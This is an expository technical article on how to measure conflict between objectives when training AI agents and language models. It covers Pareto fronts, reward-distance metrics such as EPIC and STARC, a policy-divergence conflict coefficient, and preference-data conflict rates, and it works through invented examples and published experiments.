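# Measuring conflict among the objectives of trained agents

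## What does it mean for an agent's objectives to conflict?

Developers rarely train an AI agent on a single measure of success. A household robot earns reward for speed and loses it for breaking things, while a reservoir controller has to generate power, irrigate the fields downstream and prevent floods. Each of these goals is an objective, and each has a reward function, a rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a number. Two objectives conflict when a gain on one comes with a loss on the other. Engineers and mathematicians have studied such problems for decades as multi-objective optimisation, and most of the vocabulary for trained agents comes from that field.

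A language model is a program that answers a prompt by producing text piece by piece. Its developers might want answers that are correct, short and harmless, and score every answer on all three. The correctness score might be 1 if the result matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. The brevity score might fall as the number of words rises, and a second model might grade harmlessness. The language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a given prompt. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes.

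### Rewards as a vector

The usual formal description is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines by six parts, ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩. For the language model, a state in S is the prompt together with the text so far, an action in A is the next piece of text, and the transition function T appends that piece. Prompts come from the distribution μ. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, which matters little when answers are short. This process differs from an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, only in R, which gives a vector with one entry per objective instead of a single number.

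A policy π then has a vector of returns,

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π, μ ],

where each r is a reward vector and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own random choices. With one objective, any two policies have an order: one return is higher, or they are equal. Vectors often have no such order. The figures below are invented, but they are enough to define everything that follows.

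| Policy | Correct | Short | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains every step | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| B: gives the key steps | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C: gives only a result | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| D: pads and digresses | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

A policy Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is better on every objective. None of A, B and C dominates another. Their returns make up the Pareto front, which is the set of returns of all policies that no available policy dominates.

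To choose among A, B and C, the developers need to add something, and what they usually add is a scalarisation: a function that turns the vector into one number to train on. Most often it is a weighted sum. Equal weights put C first. Weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on each of the others put B first, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 put A first. No set of positive weights selects D. (On some fronts a weighted sum also passes over policies that nothing dominates, a matter of the front's shape.)

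It is hard to predict from the weights on objectives what training will produce. Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants twice the power from a plant can't simply double the weight on power, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. They also object that a single number hides the reasons for a choice. Suppose a robot has smashed a vase, and someone asks why it did not swerve. An agent with one scalar value can report only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451 units. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and the owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Measuring conflict also requires separate numbers, because a single number hides how an action affects each objective.

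### How the rewards reach the policy

Policy gradient methods are the usual way to raise an expected reward. The model samples an answer, the reward function scores it, and training makes that answer more probable if it scored above a baseline and less probable if it scored below. The average adjustment is the gradient E[(r − b) ∇log π(y | x)], where x is the prompt, y the answer, r its reward, b the baseline, and ∇log π(y | x) the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of y fastest. Three rewards give three such gradients, and training on a weighted sum of the rewards follows the same weighted sum of the gradients.

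Developers can sometimes check correctness against an answer key, but they never have one for harmlessness. They therefore train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has labeled the better one, and training pushes it to score that answer above the other. Because a reward model only estimates an objective, its errors can make objectives appear to conflict when they don't, or hide a conflict that exists.

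Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these two steps. Developers collect people's comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then use a policy gradient method to train the language model to score highly. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because reward models tend to overrate some answers that are far from what the starting model would produce. The penalty also limits which policies training will reach.

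Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without sampling new answers. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. If the correctness label favours one answer in a pair and the harmlessness label favours the other, the two labels push the answers' relative probability in opposite directions.

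In group-relative training, of which group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the best-known form, the model writes several answers to one prompt and the reward functions score them. The baseline is the group's average score, and an answer's advantage is its score minus that baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5, so before that division two have an advantage of +0.5 and two of −0.5. Training raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others. If all the answers score the same on an objective, that objective does not affect which of them training favours.

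### Conflict, harmony and independence

*On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* (Purshouse and Fleming, 2003) covers evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions through variation and selection. It describes two objectives as in conflict when a modification that improves one worsens the other, and in harmony when a modification improves both. It adds that both relations can exist between the same two objectives in a single problem.

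In the language model example, going from D to B means cutting digressions, which raises correctness from 0.70 to 0.80 and brevity from 0.30 to 0.60. The two objectives are in harmony over this step, plausibly because padding uses up words and creates more chances for error. Going from B to C means cutting the working itself, which raises brevity again, to 0.90, but lowers correctness to 0.50. Someone who had studied only the step from D to B would have concluded that brevity and correctness do not conflict.

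Purshouse and Fleming define conflict in terms of changes. In *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues restate the definition for pairs of solutions within a chosen region, so the pairs can be counted. A pair is evidence of conflict if one solution is better on the first objective and worse on the second, and evidence of harmony if one solution is better on both. Conflict is total when every pair in the region is evidence of it. In the table, five of the six pairs show conflict between correctness and brevity. Only the pair of B and D shows harmony, so the conflict would be total without D.

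Two objectives are independent when neither affects the other. *Investigating Constraint Relationship in Evolutionary Many-Constraint Optimization* (Ming, Wang and Zhang, 2020) gives the clearest account, though it applies the three relations to constraints (conditions that a solution must meet) rather than objectives. In its example, one constraint depends only on a variable x₁ and the other only on x₂, so a solver can split the problem in two. Strict independence is probably rare in a neural network, where all the objectives act on the same parameters.

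Objectives can also appear independent when they are not. Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, in *Analysis of Objectives Relationships in Multiobjective Problems Using Trade-Off Region Maps*, distinguish global conflict, which holds across most or all of the search space, from local conflict, which holds in a restricted part of it. They plot a set of solutions on which two objectives conflict when the first is below 0.5 and are in harmony when it is above 0.5. If about as many solutions lie on each side of that point, a rank correlation over the whole set will be near zero, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the objectives are unrelated.

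Comparing objectives in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them. Three objectives, such as correctness, brevity and harmlessness, cannot all be in total conflict with one another. If the first is in total conflict with the second, and the second with the third, then whatever improves the first worsens the second and therefore improves the third, so the first and third are in total harmony. Ming and colleagues derive this for constraints, but the argument relies only on comparisons of order, so it holds for objectives too. Three objectives can still be hard to achieve together when each pair conflicts only mildly. Pinheiro and colleagues give 19 solutions with scores up to 100 on three objectives, in which the pairwise correlations are −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33. Many of the solutions score above 50 on two objectives, but none does so on all three.

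### Conflict over which set?

Strike B from the table. D now belongs to the front, since A is longer than D and C is less often correct. Moving from D to A looks like a plain case of paying for correctness with length. Now let the agent toss a coin for each prompt and answer in the manner of A or of C. Its average returns are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.925, which equal D on correctness and beat it on the other two, so D drops off the front again. Nothing about the rewards has changed in any of this, only which policies count as available. Hayes and colleagues build the dependence into their definition: the front is a property of the set of allowed policies, and whether that set includes random choice is for the designer to decide. (They note that patients would probably object to a policy that picked their medicine at random.)

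A claim that objectives conflict therefore needs to specify a set of policies. The widest such set contains all possible policies, including those that no real network could compute. Conflict over this set depends only on the task and the rewards, but it is nearly always present somewhere. For example, the shortest possible answer is an empty one, which is never correct, so brevity and correctness conflict in this sense for every language model, and knowing this is not very useful.

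A given network can represent only some of the possible policies. A small model may need to write out its working to get a sum right, while a larger one can state the result directly. Beyond a certain point, cutting more words from the small model's answers makes them less accurate, but the larger model may be able to cut many more before its accuracy falls.

The set that a training method reaches is smaller still, and apparent trade-offs here can be artefacts of the method. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining them and found better policies, so the first study's results were not the limit of what was possible.

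Outputs sampled from the current policy can suggest the opposite relationship between objectives from the one found by comparing policies. If a model answers easy questions briefly and correctly, and hard ones at length and often wrongly, then brevity and correctness appear to be in harmony across all its answers. But among the answers to a single hard question, the longer attempts may well be the better ones, which is conflict. Average returns can also hide conflict in the outputs, since a model that is correct but long-winded half the time, and brief but wrong the other half, can have the same averages as one whose answers are all middling on both counts. Hayes and colleagues therefore separate cases where people care about the average over many runs from cases where each single outcome has to be acceptable, as when a patient receives only one treatment.

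The choice of set can also manufacture conflict. If there are exactly two objectives, any two policies on the front with different returns must trade one objective against the other, because otherwise one policy would dominate the other and the latter would not be on the front. To find conflict there is no discovery; only its extent is informative. (The half-harmonious set that Pinheiro and colleagues draw is possible because their problem has a third objective.)

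Experiments by Pinheiro and colleagues suggest that the effect persists with more objectives. In one of their data sets, the task is to fill a knapsack from 1,000 items, each with four kinds of profit drawn independently at random. Among the non-dominated solutions, the correlation between two kinds of profit, averaged over five instances, was negative for all six pairs, ranging from −0.006 to −0.314. In single instances it ranged from −0.49 to +0.20. The knapsack's limited room must be part of the cause, since an item taken for one kind of profit uses space that another item might have filled. Keeping only non-dominated solutions probably contributes too, because it removes solutions that are poor on all four profits, which would have made the correlations more positive. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that a poor approximation of the Pareto front can lead to wrong conclusions.

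### Where conflict can be measured

Researchers can record conflict at several points between the writing of the rewards and the behaviour of the finished agent, and each point has its own set of objectives.

Conflict can be measured earliest in the reward functions themselves, before any agent is trained. Comparing two reward functions can show that they rank the same behaviours differently, but not whether any agent will ever produce those behaviours. For example, their rankings may differ widely on answers that no trained model would write, yet rank all other answers the same way.

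Preference data is closer to practice, because it consists of answers that a model or person actually wrote. If the same pairs are labeled for both correctness and harmlessness, a developer can see before training where the two labels favor different answers. But the data covers only the answers that someone collected. If every harmless answer collected is also vague, the labels will show a conflict even if an answer missing from the data could be both harmless and precise.

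During training, the updates and the outputs they are based on indicate how the next step is likely to affect each objective. They measure conflict only at the current parameters, and conflict may disappear or first appear a thousand steps later. A model like D can improve on every objective at once, so it will show little conflict until it becomes more like B. Conversely, each small step available now may hurt one of the objectives even though a policy that is better on all of them exists some distance away.

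Comparing the returns of finished policies shows losses that actually occurred, but not their cause. If one trained model is more correct and another is briefer, the objectives may conflict across everything the network can represent, or training may have missed a policy that beats both models on both counts. Finding such a policy would prove that the trade-off between those two models was avoidable, but training a hundred policies without finding one would not prove it unavoidable, because the next might be better on both counts.

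## Do two reward functions ask for different behaviour?

Two reward functions can have the same best policy even when their scores for the same behaviour are uncorrelated. Correlating those scores, the obvious way to compare reward functions before training, can therefore be badly misleading.

### Different numbers, same policy

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen. At each step it stays where it is or changes rooms, and the discount factor is 0.5, so a reward is worth half as much one step later. The End reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, and the Start reward is 2 for every step that begins there. Over the four possible steps (hall to hall, hall to kitchen, kitchen to hall, kitchen to kitchen), End is 0, 1, 0, 1 and Start is 0, 0, 2, 2, so their correlation is zero. But a step that ends in the kitchen is always followed by one that begins there, so each End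 reward of 1 is followed by a Start reward of 2, which the discount reduces to 1. The two returns therefore differ only by a fixed bonus of 2 in Start when the robot begins in the kitchen, and any policy that does better on one reward does better on the other by the same amount.

End and Start differ by potential-based shaping. A potential Φ gives each state a number, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run these additions cancel, because a state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Only −Φ of the first state remains, which the policy can't affect. Start is End shaped with a potential of −2 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. If the kitchen's potential were −4, the correlation would be −0.24, and an analyst could report a conflict between two rewards that rank all policies identically.

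Designers often add shaping to reward progress towards a distant goal, so that the agent learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that any other kind of addition to the reward changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

The problem is simpler for language models that receive one score per finished answer. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how policies rank, but it changes the correlation between two reward functions when that is computed across prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation fixes this.

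### The EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes shaping from reward functions before comparing them. EPIC was meant for checking a learned reward function against the true one without training a policy, but it can compare any two reward functions, including those of two objectives. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), for example, infers rewards for several objectives from demonstrations and includes an EPIC term in its training loss.

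EPIC first replaces each reward R with a canonical version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states, drawn independently. The formula adds the discounted average reward for a step out of s′, subtracts the average for a step out of s, and then subtracts a constant. If shaping has raised the potential of s′, the reward for arriving there is higher, but the average reward for leaving is lower by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel.

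This example draws both rooms with equal probability. Under Start, the step from hall to kitchen has a raw reward of 0. A step out of the kitchen earns 2, which the discount reduces to 1, and a step out of the hall earns 0. A step out of a random room earns 1 on average, or 0.5 after the discount. The canonical reward is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table gives the other values and also includes a Rest reward, which subtracts 1 whenever the robot changes rooms.

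| Step | End | Start | Rest | C(End) | C(Start) | C(Rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall → hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| hall → kitchen | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| kitchen → hall | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| kitchen → kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over some chosen distribution of steps, and converts it to the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). End and Start now have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. End and Rest have a correlation of 0, which gives a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. A reward and its negation have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1. The distance is not linear in the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 already gives a distance of 0.22. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, so the distance also doesn't reflect how heavily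 the developers weight each objective.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here means the return on reward A that an agent loses by following the best policy for reward B instead of the best policy for A:

regret ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of reward A's values. K is a penalty for poor coverage, and it is large if either optimal policy often takes steps that are rare in the chosen distribution. The possible loss falls to zero as D does. The bound holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount, if the coverage condition also holds there.

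At larger distances the bound is too loose to be very informative. For End and Rest it is at least 64, although no policy in the two rooms can lose more than 2 on End. A large distance also doesn't guarantee any regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, all policies earn the same, so even opposite rewards cause no regret. They also give a less extreme example, in which two rewards on a three-by-three grid are at a distance of 0.27. Both rewards have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but if it sometimes slips, one of them makes it worthwhile to take a detour away from a penalised square.

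Gleave and colleagues ran their experiments in a maze where the agent has to get around a wall. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one led to policies with returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from the true reward. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −27 and −31. In a second maze with the wall moved, the two close rewards again did far better than the two distant ones, although the closer of the two did slightly worse than the other (−6.3 against −5.0). These results are encouraging, but they cover only a handful of rewards. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward on which the measure fails. This reward, called Mirage, matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance was 0.02 when measured on the steps of a randomly acting agent, which rarely reaches that spot, but the policy trained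 on it returned −30. Mixing in steps from an expert policy raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture reached the far side of the wall more often.

Another difficulty is that EPIC draws s and s′ independently, so it may score transitions that could never happen. A learned reward model has not been trained on such transitions, and its scores for them may be meaningless. Wulfe and colleagues raise this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) and propose a variant, DARD, that uses the environment's own transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case where the data cover few of the possible transitions.

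### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward's values, when it should compare it with the difference in return between the best and worst policies. That difference can be small even when the reward's values are large. They also show that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

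Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics canonicalise each reward, divide it by its size and measure the distance between the results. Because the canonical form depends on the environment, it can remove one more irrelevant difference. If an action is equally likely to lead to the hall or the kitchen, the robot's average reward is the same whether it gets 1 in either room, or 2 in the kitchen and nothing in the hall.

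With J₁ and J₂ for the returns on the two rewards and d for a STARC distance, the main results are these. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards order all policies the same way. If policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ on reward 2, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs reward 1 at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

where U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least that large. A lower bound is possible here, despite the example of the random environment, because the metric takes the environment into account.

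In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Estimating the distance is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put four rewards in the expected order of distance from the original, so they may be good enough for ranking.

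STARC's lower bound is close to a statement about conflict, since it concerns a switch between policies that lowers the return on objective 1 without lowering the return on objective 2. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that goes further. If two rewards order policies differently, they must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the rewards is indifferent among all policies. The conflict may, however, arise only among policies nobody would want.

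### Uncorrelated rewards with one best policy

Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen and is trained on both End and Rest. Staying put earns 2 on End and 0 on Rest, the highest possible return on each, so the robot faces no trade-off even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.71. The conflict that the theory predicts is between worse policies, which the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Leaving for the hall and coming straight back earns 1 on End and −1.5 on Rest, while leaving and not coming back earns 0 and −1.

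If the robot starts in the hall instead, going to the kitchen earns 2 on End and −1 on Rest, and staying earns 0 on both. The robot now faces a trade-off between the two reward functions, but the EPIC distance is still 0.71 because it doesn't depend on the starting room.

Even the sign of the correlation can be misleading. For example, two prompts might each have three possible answers, with every answer scored once for correctness and once for brevity. For a single prompt, shaping can only add a constant, so the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the two sets of scores.

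| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 1, 1 | 1, 0.8 |
| Answer Y | 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 1 |
| Answer Z | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| Correlation | −0.34 | 0.93 |
| Distance | 0.82 | 0.19 |

On the first prompt the scores are far apart, but X is best on both. On the second they are close together, but the model has to choose between X and Y. The correlation is dominated by Z, which nobody wants. (The small distance isn't wrong about the stakes, since the choice costs at most 0.2 on either score.)

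*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats a reward model as better if its EPIC distance from the true reward is lower. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, and compared each round's best reward with a reference reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 over ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 over a set of simulated-physics tasks. On single tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction. Evidently, rewards far from the reference could still train good policies. I don't think this refutes EPIC, because the guarantee is only that rewards a small distance apart lead to similarly good policies. The study also sampled its steps from competent policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues recommend broader coverage. But the result is a good reason not to assume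 that a large distance will lead to a worse policy.

### Comparing the behaviour itself

A more direct approach is to find the best policy for each objective and check whether those policies behave differently. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) quantify this with the objective conflict coefficient in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*.

They begin with a basis of K policies, chosen so that the optimal policy for any weighting of the objectives behaves like some mixture of them. For each basis policy k and each step h, let d(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step, and let d̄(s, a) be the average of this probability over the K policies. The chi-squared divergence of a policy from the average is

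χ² = Σ (d − d̄)² / d̄,

summed over all states and actions that the average includes. The coefficient Γ is the largest such divergence over all steps and all basis policies.

If two policies are identical, both equal their average, so Γ = 0. If they are disjoint, meaning they never visit the same state-action pair, the average gives each pair half the probability it has under the policy that visits it. When each policy always visits a single pair, Γ = (1 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 1, and Γ is still 1 if the visits are spread over more pairs. If the policies coincide half the time and are disjoint otherwise, Γ = 0.5. With K disjoint policies, Γ reaches its maximum of K − 1, so values for bases of different sizes are not directly comparable.

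For the robot, Γ makes the distinction that EPIC misses. When the robot starts in the kitchen, the best policies for End and Rest both keep it there, and Γ = 0. When it starts in the hall, one policy moves it and the other doesn't, and Γ = 1.

### Conflict as a cost of learning

Zhang and colleagues use Γ to bound how slowly an agent learns. In each of T episodes the agent receives a set of weights, and its regret is the total shortfall from the best policy for each episode's weights. They prove that for one algorithm, with high probability, this regret grows no faster than

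H √( C (1 + Γ) T · log terms ),

where H is the length of an episode and C measures how hard the environment is to explore. Γ comes in because the agent learns from pooled experience. If K policies go to entirely different places, only about 1/K of the pool is relevant to any one of them, and estimates for that policy can have up to 1 + Γ = K times the variance. For two policies, going from full overlap to none raises the bound by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

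A family of environments gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound except for C and the log terms. Each environment has K separate branches, one per objective, with an unknown better option in each branch. No algorithm can avoid regret of order H√(KT) on this family. The lower bound does not cover partial overlap, because visits are disjoint in all of these environments.

This regret compares the agent, which is given the weights, with the best policy for those weights, even if that policy does poorly on some objectives. It therefore does not measure how much pursuing one objective reduces performance on another. A high Γ means that the agent has several different behaviours to learn.

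The proof also needs strong assumptions. Every optimal policy, and every policy the agent tries, must be an exact mixture of the basis policies, and past experience must include enough of each basis policy. The class of value functions must also be able to represent the correct values. Zhang and colleagues checked the mixture assumption for optimal policies and found that it can fail by a wide margin. On a simulated hopping robot, the average error was 0.44 with three basis policies selected from a pool of candidates and 0.23 with fifteen. With the three policies that their practical algorithm learned, it was 1.33. A relaxed version of the theorem tolerates an error of ε but adds a term of order HεT to the regret. Since an episode can never lose more than H, an error above 1 would make that bound uninformative. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounds do not directly apply to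 the practical algorithm.

That algorithm, the routed ensemble, keeps several policies. It assigns each recorded run to the policy that scores best on it under the current weights, and trains each policy only on the runs assigned to it. On ten robot-arm tasks it succeeded 85.6% of the time, against 82.0% for the strongest baseline and 81.3% when the runs were assigned at random, which is evidence for routing but not for Γ.

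The most direct test of Γ varied the distance between two goals. At separations of 0, 2 and 8, Γ was 0, 0.74 and 1.00, and routing reduced regret by 0, 5.77 and 36.03. The benefit of routing increased with Γ, as predicted, but between the last two settings it grew much faster than predicted, rising sixfold while √(1 + Γ) rose by only 7%. Γ is close to its ceiling at these settings, and presumably a wrong turn adds more regret when the goals are further apart. Three settings of a single variable can't separate these effects. Zhang and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation between Γ and their estimate of how much training on an extra objective helps a target objective.

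In the experiments they calculated Γ from states alone, averaged over time, using one policy trained on each objective. This version is easier to estimate, but for the robot that starts in the hall, it gives 0.82 over ten time points instead of 1, because both policies share the first state. Because it needs trained policies, it cannot be used to check for conflict before training, as EPIC can, and a badly trained policy would distort it.

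Γ would need particular care with language models, because the state includes all the text so far. Two policies that open their answers with different words share no visits from the first word onward, so Γ = 1 even if the answers are equally correct and equally harmless. Γ can also understate conflict. Suppose two policies give identical answers except on the one prompt in a hundred that requests something dangerous, where the policy trained for helpfulness complies and the policy trained for harmlessness refuses. Γ is then only 0.01, although on those prompts the best answer for one objective is the worst for the other.

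## Can conflict be predicted from preference data?

If a preference dataset labels the same pairs of answers for two objectives, a developer can count how often the labels disagree. In the few experiments that have tested this measure, a high count correctly predicted a trade-off, but training did not always improve both objectives when the count was low.

### Two measurements

The preference-pair conflict rate is how often the labels for two objectives favour different responses, among response pairs labelled for both. The calculation excludes pairs tied on either objective.

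The reference-model score correlation is the correlation between two objectives' scores on answers from the reference model, the model that preference training starts from. The reference model answers each test prompt once, and a reward model scores each answer on both objectives. The correlation is high if answers that score well on one objective also tend to score well on the other.

In the invented example below, each answer has a score from 0 to 4 for correctness, followed by one for brevity.

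| Prompt | Answer X | Answer Y | More correct | Shorter | Reference model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | X | Y | 4, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | X | Y | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | X | Y | 2, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | tie | Y | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | X | X | 0, 1 |

Prompt 4 doesn't count because of the tie. The two objectives disagree on three of the remaining four pairs, so the conflict rate is 0.75. The reference model's scores average 2 on each objective. The squared deviations sum to 10 for each objective, and the products of the deviations sum to 8, so the correlation is 8/10 = 0.8.

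The conflict rate suggests that correctness and brevity are opposed, while the correlation suggests that they go together. The two measures differ because the correlation compares answers to different prompts, and prompts 1 and 2 may just be easy. The conflict rate compares two answers to the same prompt, which is closer to the choice that training affects. Subtracting each prompt's average score would also help, but only with several answers per prompt.

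Two unrelated objectives would disagree by chance on about half of all pairs, which is a conflict rate of 0.5. A rate of 0.2 means that the objectives usually agree. Some studies count a pair as conflicting if any two of K objectives disagree on it. For unrelated objectives, the share of conflicting pairs is then 1 − 2^(1−K), which is 0.75 for three objectives and 0.94 for five, so this share tends to rise as a dataset adds objectives.

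In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used reward models to score a starting model's own outputs. On two dialogue datasets, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, far below chance. On a summarisation task, a general reward model and one for faithfulness to the source agreed on 44%, close to chance. When Lee and colleagues trained separate models on different weightings of the two summarisation rewards, the models ended up with similar scores, showing little trade-off between the rewards.

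If neither of two objectives affects the other, a model may be able to improve on both. Such unrelated objectives are easy to mistake for conflicting ones. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), for example, reports that training on human preference gives no signal about aesthetics and calls this "reward conflict".

### A test on seven pairs of objectives

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether the two measurements predict the result of training. They combined helpfulness with one other objective at a time. Four of the other objectives came from HelpSteer, where people scored the answers, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored them. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones, which makes eight settings.

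Their training method was multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which extends DPO to two objectives. The training pairs carry helpfulness labels. A separate reward model represents the other objective, and m is the amount by which it scores the more helpful answer above the less helpful one. Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the more helpful answer relative to the other. DPO raises βd, where the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. MODPO instead raises

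z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w,

where w is the weight on helpfulness. Rearranging gives βd = wz + (1 − w)m, so the model's new preference between the answers is a weighted average of a helpfulness preference z and the other objective's margin m. If w is 0.5, z is 2 and m is −2, then βd is 0, and the model favours neither answer more than it did before training.

Tsoi and Dönmez trained models with 7 billion parameters at five or six weights per setting. They had each model answer 400 new prompts and compared its average scores with the reference model's. The scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model that grades many objectives at once.

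| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
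| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

The HelpSteer results mostly fit the predictions. At a weight of 0.1, for example, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. For complexity, average helpfulness exceeded the reference at all five weights, but three of the gains were small, and Tsoi and Dönmez apparently did not count gains within the margin of error.

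Training for shorter answers produced the expected trade-off. Low weights on helpfulness made answers shorter but less helpful, and high weights made them longer but more helpful. At a weight of 0.1, helpfulness fell from 0.621 to 0.573 and verbosity from 0.420 to 0.282, while at 0.9 they rose to 0.690 and 0.547. At 0.4, however, verbosity fell to 0.343 and helpfulness stayed roughly level at 0.628. The trade-off therefore depended on the starting point. The reference model evidently used words that contributed little to helpfulness, so training could remove some of them with almost no loss of helpfulness.

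The predictions failed on UltraFeedback. All three objectives had high correlations with helpfulness and conflict rates well below chance, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference on the second objective. When that objective was honesty or instruction-following, helpfulness also fell at every weight. A fall in both scores is a training failure rather than a conflict, because neither objective gained. Only truthfulness showed anything like a trade-off. At a weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.430 to 0.463 while truthfulness fell from 0.602 to 0.507.

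Tsoi and Dönmez saw the same thing with correctness on HelpSteer when they limited training examples to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 2,048, which left about a third of the pairs. The correlation was still 0.98 and the conflict rate 0.02, but at the three highest weights both scores fell below the reference. Low conflict therefore suggests that scores on two objectives will move in the same direction, which may be down.

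### Length and repetition

The UltraFeedback models had started to write very long, repetitive answers. Average length rose from 234 words for the reference model to as many as 972, and in the worst case 97% of answers contained a repeated four-token sequence, compared with 48% for the reference. Such repetition is common with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token and can get stuck in a loop.

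To check whether this had affected the scores, Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same trained models, with a penalty for repetition and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. Average length roughly halved on both datasets. The HelpSteer scores barely changed on average, but on UltraFeedback, helpfulness rose by 0.137 and the second objective by 0.125.

The new decoding also changed the reference model's scores, so a fair comparison uses it for both the trained and reference models. With it, the trained models' average scores on both objectives were higher than the reference model's at every weight in six of the eight settings, including honesty and instruction-following. In the other two, shorter answers still traded off against helpfulness, and truthfulness remained below the reference at every weight.

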